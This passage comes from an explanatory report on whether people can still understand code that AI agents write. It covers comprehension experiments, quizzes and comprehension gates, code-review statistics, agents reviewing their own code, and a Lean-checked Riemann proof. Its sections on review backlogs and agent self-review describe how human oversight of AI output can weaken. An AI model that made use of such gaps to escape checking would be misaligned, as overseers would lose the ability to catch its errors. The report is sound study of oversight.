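Within the agent group, students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted them by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The students who went file by file also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Students in the agent group recognized that they understood their code less well, but preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

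### Why some experiments find no loss

Two smaller studies found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. They passed an average of 4.2 of the 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

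In a study of 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues found that participants who had let AI direct their work were less able to explain it. They also found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it.

Neither result is good evidence that delegation is harmless, because studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the students also had half an hour to get to know the application before they used Copilot. This should have raised their second score and may have hidden a loss.

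The type of work probably matters too. In the experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, people who worked without an agent or AI chat wrote much or all of the program themselves, so they had a good chance of understanding it. In Qiao and colleagues' study, nobody had written the existing application. Students got only about half the questions right even without Copilot, so they had less understanding to lose. Most professional programming involves changing existing code, and the loss from any one change may be small. These experiments lasted a couple of hours at most, too short to show whether small losses add up over months of delegated changes.

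The studies also measured different things, including memory of code, knowledge of a library, and the ability to find faults. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) distinguishes understanding a solution from understanding the process that led to it. This distinction is useful for delegated work because someone might remember exactly what they asked an agent to do but not know how the code does it.

Despite these differences, how people used AI mattered across the studies. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the students who understood the application better looked back over the code 4.7 times as often as the others after writing or inserting some. The students who understood less spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the rest. These are only correlations, and better programmers may simply check more. But they are a reason not to assume that someone who spent a long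 time reading a model's answers understood the code.

Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. This figure doesn't measure how often that happens. The researchers also observed 14 developers at work and concluded that understanding depended on having written the code or on the code following the team's conventions, rather than on seniority. A team might therefore make agents' work easier to understand, before anyone generates an explainer, by having the agents follow the team's usual conventions.

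### Five questions at the end

Each of Litt's explainers ends with an interactive quiz of five questions about the change, meant to expose the illusion of understanding. Litt's rule is that he must pass the quiz before sending code to anyone else, and the same rule applies when he reviews other people's code. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator", because an agent can otherwise produce changes faster than he can understand them.

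The idea comes from Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, who put quizzes inside their essays. It is based on retrieval practice, which means trying to recall something instead of looking at it again. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it did better on a test five minutes later, but those who had practiced recalling it did better after a week. Rereading can make a text feel familiar, while trying to recall it strengthens the memory and shows you what you have forgotten.

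Matuschak and Nielsen also use spaced repetition, which means asking the same questions again at increasing intervals. Litt describes taking the quiz when preparing to share or review code. A quiz at that point is a good way to catch inattentive reading, but passing it is weak evidence that he will remember the material in three months when the code needs changing. A team could later repeat a few of the questions about the most important parts of a system, as long as it removes any about code that has since changed.

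### When the quiz comes from the explainer

The same model writes Litt's explainer and quiz, so someone may be able to pass by remembering the explainer without knowing anything else about the code. This matters only if the explainer is wrong or incomplete. Suppose a model writes in the explainer that MenuGen's repair script updated all the old payments, when it skipped some. The model might then write a quiz question about which payments the script updated, with "all of them" as the correct answer. A reader who believed the explainer would pass, and one who had read the code carefully would fail. If the explainer left out the skipped payments, the quiz probably would too.

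It would be safer to have the model write the questions in a new session, using the code but not the explainer. Ordinary software can supply some of the answers. For their questions about what was in a student's program, Balepur and colleagues took the correct answers directly from the code and used a model only to write the wrong options. To check that the wording didn't give the answers away, they also had two people answer a set of questions without seeing the code. The two got 38% right, which is worse than guessing. A reader's mistakes on questions made this way can show what the explainer got wrong or left out.

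A still stronger test is to have the reader predict what the program will do, then run it. It could work like this:

1. A colleague, or a model that hasn't seen the explainer, chooses a few cases, including some that the explainer doesn't mention.
2. The reader writes down what the program will do in each case and why, without looking at the code.
3. Someone runs the program on a copy of the data and compares the results with the predictions.
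4. The reader investigates every mismatch before approving the change.

For MenuGen, the cases might include a customer who pays from a second email address, two customers who share an address, and an old payment that matches more than one account. Someone who had read that the script updated every old payment would expect it to assign that last payment to an account. Running the script would show that it hadn't. The program's output determines the correct answer, so a mistaken model can't mark the wrong prediction as correct. If the reader understood the intended design correctly and the prediction still doesn't match the output, the program may have a bug.

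A reader can often answer a prediction question by guessing that a sensible program will do the sensible thing, so the test should also ask about the steps in between, such as which customer record the app will look up. Showing the relevant code first might make the questions too easy. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students with the agent did clearly worse on every type of question except those about changing a displayed snippet, possibly because they could work out those answers from general programming knowledge.

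The test also works poorly when a change isn't supposed to affect a program's behavior. For Toub's cleanup, "nothing will change" would have been the right prediction in every case, even though the agent had missed many files. And even when a program does what the reader predicted, somebody still has to decide whether it should do that.

### Comprehension gates

Litt's rule is voluntary, but a comprehension gate makes it compulsory by blocking work until a person shows they understand it. The programmers whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed suggest several versions. One would require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before the team puts it into use. In another, the author is expected to explain how the code works normally, how it can fail and why they chose that approach. In a third, the agent quizzes the programmer and won't save the change to the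 project's history until they can explain it.

Tavantzis and colleagues recommend treating a poor explanation as a gap to close before merging the code, rather than a reason to reject the code. They also advise against using comprehension scores to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't understand. The suggestions are sensible, but the review collects programmers' proposals and doesn't test whether such checks work.

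People may also get AI to take the quiz for them. In the first two pilots of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, around a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A programmer with a deadline could easily paste five questions into a chatbot. A short conversation with a colleague would be harder to fake, but it would also take up the colleague's time.

At least one experiment has tested a gate. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), 78 novice programmers built a web app for choosing university courses. Of three groups of 26, one worked without AI, one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one used the same model with a gate.

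Participants in the gated group had to explain in their own words how each substantial piece of generated code worked before they could add it. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and let the code through if the score was at least 3. Otherwise, GPT-4o asked two or three questions to guide the participant toward what they had missed. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average. Explanations most often failed because they only restated the code or the participant's request.

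After up to 90 minutes of building, everyone lost access to AI. The researcher then added a bug to each app that could make a newly added course vanish when the page reloaded, and participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | AI without a gate | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Average score for the app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Fixed the bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

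The gate added about 16 minutes, but people with it still finished faster than those without AI. Far more of them fixed the bug than in the group that used AI freely, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Like the high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's study, the six people who used AI freely and fixed the bug had asked for explanations much more often than the 20 who didn't fix it.

However, the gate may have prepared people unusually well for this particular bug. It prompted them to explain how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the app keeps track of), and the bug was in a state update. One of Sankaranarayanan's examples of a passing explanation describes the app waiting for the database to confirm a change before updating the list of courses, which is what the bug stopped it from doing. A fairer test would put the bug somewhere the gate hadn't drawn attention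 to. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that being slowed down may have helped people, independently of having to explain anything. The group without AI is hard to compare with the others because it had met only 42% of the app's requirements when time ran out.

The trial tested novices who explained code in their own words while building an app, so it is only indirect evidence about Litt's quiz, which an experienced programmer takes after reading about a finished change. A direct test would give reviewers the same explainer, with or without the quiz, and count how many planted faults they catch. A third group would read the explainer and then spend the quiz time reading the code, to show whether the questions help beyond making reviewers take longer.

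Most people in the gated group initially found the gate annoying or obstructive, though one said it made them realize "I didn't actually know why the state was updating". If a team gates every change, its members will probably learn to get through gates quickly. Some programmers in Tavantzis and colleagues' review would insist on human ownership mainly for logins, payments, deleting data and database changes, and would accept a shallower understanding of short-lived prototypes. By that standard, a gate belongs on MenuGen's payment repair but not on a page that someone will use once to sort 30 tickets.

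## Whether understanding keeps pace with output

A comprehension gate can let through only as much work as people have time to understand. This limit is tolerable for one payment repair. But if agents produce more every month, either the queue at the gate gets longer or the team sends a smaller share of its work through it.

### What would have to keep pace

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. If a day's changes take more hours to review than reviewers have that day, a backlog builds up. But a team can clear any backlog by approving changes unread, so a short backlog doesn't show that anybody understands the work. Another useful measure is the share of the work that at least one person understands well enough to explain and change.

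Work can also become too difficult for people to understand, however much time they have. A competent programmer could follow all of Toub's cleanup in an afternoon or two, even though it touched 112 files. The same programmer wouldn't be able to follow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis just by spending another afternoon on it.

People don't need to understand everything that agents produce. A page for sorting 30 tickets might add a thousand lines that the team won't need to understand next month. Tavantzis and colleagues count missing understanding as cognitive debt only if somebody needs it, so output can grow much faster than understanding without creating debt, as long as people understand the parts they need to.

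### How fast output is growing

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organization that tests what models can do. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

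METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people who set the times were unusually slow or fast.

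Time horizons don't measure how much there is to review. A 27-hour task might end in 10,000 new lines of code or in a one-line fix for a fault that was very hard to find, and the horizon doesn't show how many tasks people hand over. It is a better guide to how hard the review is. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so a reviewer of its longest work has to pick out the good results when half are bad.

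OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, and that OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. These figures don't measure how much reviewing people have to do. An agent that needs less help saves its supervisor time, but the supervisor learns less about the work.

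An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, comes closer to measuring the volume of output. In mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization, up from less than one before June. But this ratio counts running time, so an agent that spends six hours on a dead end raises it without producing anything to read.

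Figures from Meta are better for this purpose because they count the code itself. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that lines per human-written change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents. Multiplying the two suggests that each developer now submits about three times as many lines as a year earlier, doubling roughly every seven months. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

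Seven months is about twice METR's doubling time, so using the time horizon as a stand-in for review load would greatly overestimate how fast Meta's review load is growing. But some teams have seen much faster growth. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams et al., 2026) describes an organization where AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The person who reported this couldn't say what the extra code was worth, and compared the number to a canary in a coal mine.

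### Review at 655 firms

The best evidence on how reviewers are coping is a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, summarized in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Chen and Stratton had work records for 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare each firm before and after adoption with firms that had not yet adopted the tools.

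| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |

Review labor grew almost exactly as much as the code did. The typical firm kept up in hours spent on review by moving people from writing code to reading it, though each change took longer to get through review. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Two days before publishing the summary, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the study.

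Woodruff still has reservations. Firms that pay for software to analyze their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports could miss a rise in serious outages. The study also can't show directly whether reviewers understood what they approved, although longer reviews with more comments are what you would expect if they were trying to.

One of its findings suggests that this may get harder. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm can't double its reviewing capacity just by hiring more programmers. Many of these reviewers presumably know the code because they wrote some of it before agents took over, much as the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described had once run the process by hand. As agents write more of the code, reviewers will have to learn it some other way, possibly from explainers.

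Firms will also have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review accelerates as quickly as coding. Woodruff points out that a firm can reduce its approval times by helping people understand changes faster or by approving more of them automatically, and that a dashboard would look the same either way.

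### Less attention to each line

Evidence from public code on GitHub is less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on the others, so reviewers don't seem to be neglecting only work done with AI.

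Part of the fall in comments per line may be arithmetic, since the rate halves if a pull request doubles in length and the reviewer still leaves three comments. AI reviewers may also make some of the comments that people used to make. But longer changes usually have more that can go wrong, and a reviewer who gives each pull request the same attention as before closely checks a smaller share of the code.

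Many changes get no human review, whether agents or people wrote them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the average project, people merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests without a human review, compared with 30.5% of those written by people. The share for agents' work fell over the period studied. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found that about a third of pull requests in team projects were merged without approval. Reviewsaur sells summaries and quizzes for code changes, so it has an interest in making reviewers look careless. Even so, its most damning figure is small, at 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the diff in a sample of 77,949 merged pull requests.

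It also found, more worryingly, that reviewers gave changes of over 1,000 lines about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones. If agents keep making changes longer, scrutiny per line would fall even if reviewers kept the same habits.

Reviewing habits may be changing too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while the time a pull request took to get a review rose about 3.5-fold. The study suggests that people with growing workloads are approving by reflex. Neither a general rise in approvals nor smaller changes would explain the trend, because the approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period and the agents' changes weren't getting smaller. But reviewers may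 also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case more of the results would deserve approval. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to count the faults that reviewers let through.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organizations already relied on agents to review the code those agents wrote. An AI review company sponsored the survey.

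Such tools may not relieve the pressure on reviewers on their own. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. Developers rated other remedies most useful, including giving review more resources, having authors check more before they submit a change, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most.

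Something similar may be happening in science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A scientist may understand a hypothesis well but have no laboratory time to test it, so a backlog of experiments isn't the same as a lack of understanding. But both arise because the effort needed to produce candidates has fallen faster than the effort needed to check them.

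### Teams that have stopped reading everything

The people who build coding agents also use them heavily, so their experience may be an early sign of what other teams will face. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 of these builders at 12 organizations between February and May 2026. One said a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, with "really no way to read it". Another described a backlog of pull requests from colleagues who worked quickly but didn't review each other's work.

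Several knew exactly what they were putting off. One compared a piece of AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt there was no choice except to keep going. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for understanding that people knowingly postpone. In Tavantzis and colleagues' review, programmers described debt that often went unnoticed until something broke. Knowing about the debt earlier helps only if somebody has time to go back and work out what the code does.

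The researchers then asked 80 people who build such agents to rate possible remedies. Only 53.9% thought it effective to hand the code nobody understands back to an AI to maintain, while 67.1% thought the same of keeping good specifications and tests so that an agent can regenerate the code when needed. For a different problem, 83.8% approved of writing down a project's recurring pitfalls and conventions for agents to use. These ratings are opinions, but they come from people who sell agents and have little reason to be pessimistic about them.

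A team at OpenAI went further and made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines, all written by the company's Codex agent, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. As the agent sped up, the team's "bottleneck became human QA capacity", meaning people's time to check that the product worked, so the team gave the agent ways to do more of the checking itself. It can now run the app, record a video of a bug, fix it, and record a second video showing that the fix works, and other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

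The engineers still spent every Friday cleaning up bad code until that took too much time. They replaced the Friday cleanups with written rules and agents that regularly look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, fixing a mistake wastes less time than making everyone wait. That is reasonable for an internal product whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but less so for MenuGen's payments. The team reports that the approach has worked well so far, but doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, which is where a lack of understanding would be most likely to show.

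Karpathy sees the same trend at the leading AI companies. *LLMの理解がここまで分かれてしまった理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post from October, reports that he believes that about 5,000 people have access to systems in which thousands of agents can work together for weeks, and that human review and understanding are starting to fall behind there. This is one insider's impression, but it helps explain why he puts so much hope in explainers and disposable software.

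### How much time an explainer could buy

A calculation with invented numbers shows what such aids would have to achieve. Suppose agents change 6,000 lines of a program every day and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading everything takes 15 hours, the full working day of about two people. That much code is plausible, since Lopopolo's figures work out to roughly 2,300 lines per engineer per day, and three engineers at that rate would exceed 6,000.

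Suppose the agents also produce an explainer that takes an hour to study, and the reviewers read a random 10% of the lines, which takes 1.5 hours. The whole review then takes 2.5 hours, a sixth of the time needed to read every line.

The reviewers will miss more errors, though. Say they catch 80% of the errors they see, and the explainer exposes 40% of the errors in the lines they don't read. If errors are spread evenly through the code, the share they catch is

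0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 37%

instead of 80%. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on the alternative. A team that really has 15 hours would more than double the number of errors that get through. But a team with only 2.5 hours and no explainer could read just 1,000 lines, and would catch about 13%. For that team, the explainer is worth its hour as long as it exposes more than about 7% of the errors in the unread lines.

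The sixfold saving also doesn't last. If output doubles every four months and the explainer gets longer in proportion, both will grow sixfold in about ten months (log₂(6) ≈ 2.6 doublings). The agents will then be changing 36,000 lines a day, and review will take 15 hours again.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Assumption | Hours a day now | Errors caught | Months until review takes 15 hours |
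|---|---|---|---|
| Read every line, no explainer | 15 | 80% | 0 |
| Original example | 2.5 | 37% | 10 |
| Explainer exposes 80% of errors in unread lines | 2.5 | 66% | 10 |
| Explainer exposes 10% of them | 2.5 | 15% | 10 |
| Reviewers read 30% of the lines | 5.5 | 46% | 6 |
| The 10% that reviewers read contains half the errors | 2.5 | 56% | 10 |
| Explainer makes reviewers less alert, so they catch 60% of errors they see | 2.5 | 28% | 10 |

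Choosing which lines to read helps a lot. If the team can pick the riskiest 10%, such as the code that handles payments, it catches 56% of the errors in the same 2.5 hours. That is more than it would catch by reading three times as many lines at random, and as many as it would catch if the explainer exposed 67% of errors instead of 40%. This result also supports Murphy-Hill's finding that developers want to focus on what matters most.

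The 40% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. An explainer that omits the same things the agent overlooked might expose hardly any of the serious errors, while a timeline of what the program actually did might expose most of them. A team could estimate its own figure by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers find.

The speed of growth matters just as much. With Meta's doubling time of about seven months, growth in output cancels the saving after about 19 months. Code grew by 44% after the firms in Chen and Stratton's study adopted agents, and a reviewer could offset that by spending 31% less time on each line. Most firms may therefore be able to keep up for some time with fairly ordinary improvements, but this is harder for a team whose output keeps doubling.

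Such a team can't rely on a single improvement, however large. To gain another ten months, it would need a second sixfold saving, which means reviewing 6,000 lines of changes in 25 minutes instead of 2.5 hours. If the explainer always took an hour to read, however much code it covered, the original ten months would stretch to 13, but each page would have to describe many more lines and readers would probably find fewer errors.

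Counting only hours also makes the outcome look better than it is. At one error per 1,000 lines, the reviewers in the original example let about four errors through each day. Ten months later they would let 23 through each day, while still catching 37%. To keep that number from rising, the agents would have to make fewer errors per line as they wrote more lines. They may well do so, but the improvement would then come from the agents, not from people understanding more.

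The calculation also assumes that people have to understand a fixed share of the lines. They might instead, as Haldar suggests, study a specification that grows much more slowly than the code. This is probably the only way for understanding to keep pace with repeated doublings, because people can't keep reading faster. It works only if something else reliably ensures that the code matches the specification.

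### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics already has something like that connection in Lean. Alpöge released a Riemann proof of 17 million lines on 20 November 2026, and the Lean community certified it in a day. At the invented example's 400 lines an hour, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to read it.

Lean checks the steps, but people still have to check that the theorem's statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. These checks are short compared with reading the proof, and they don't get longer when the proof does. So people have kept pace with an enormous amount of output when it comes to verifying it.

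Levent Alpöge's understanding fell behind Claude's output even though he was guiding the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A proof of 76,000 lines, about 220 times shorter, followed on 25 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both versions. At the same invented reading speed, the new version would take 190 hours to read, or about five working weeks. That saving is far greater than the sixfold one in the example, and it took five days to achieve.

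Length isn't the main obstacle to understanding a proof, however. A single line of Lean can use a theorem that takes a textbook chapter to explain, and shortening a proof can make it denser. Even someone who read all 76,000 lines and agreed with each might not see the idea that makes the argument work. So far mathematicians have had little to study besides those lines and Alpöge's four-page note, because the 60,000-page written version is unreleased.

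A good explainer would need to be longer than four pages and shorter than 60,000. It might state the main steps, say why each is necessary, and show where simpler approaches fail. The proof is an unusually good subject for a generated explainer because a model could link every step to a theorem that Lean has checked. A false step would then be much easier to catch than a false sentence about MenuGen. But Lean can't check whether the explainer picks out the right ideas. Mathematicians could test that by trying to apply the method to a related problem, or by predicting which part of the proof would fail without one of its assumptions.

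Number theorists also have plenty of time, because a proof doesn't change after it is finished. They can spend ten years understanding this one and use the theorem in the meantime. The people responsible for a program have less time because agents keep changing it. If they understand a payment system a year late, the version they studied may no longer exist.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

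Time won't help if the work is beyond human ability. Some evidence from chess suggests that top experts can still learn from a system much better than they are. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player.

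AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words, so the researchers looked for concepts in its neural network. When the network processes a position, its neurons produce a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse alternatives. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and found positions that showed it clearly.

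They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn and that human play didn't seem to contain. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training the weaker network on the example positions and checking whether it began to choose better moves in other positions that involved the same concept. They tested whether the concept was new by comparing it with patterns from human games.

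Four top grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They learned from examples and practice, without a written explanation of the concepts.

This is encouraging, because the players already knew nearly everything that people know about chess and still learned something from AlphaZero. But with only four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, since the researchers had removed the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn. And the players were among the best in the world, so the study provides little evidence about how well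 a reviewer who is new to a codebase would learn.

Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to the grandmasters took a lot of work, because a research team had to find, filter and illustrate each one before the grandmasters could study it. Models that can write may do much of that work for their own ideas, which is roughly what Karpathy is asking of them. AlphaZero also stayed the same while the grandmasters studied it, whereas a programmer who spends a week learning how an agent designed a system may find that the agent has since redesigned part of it.
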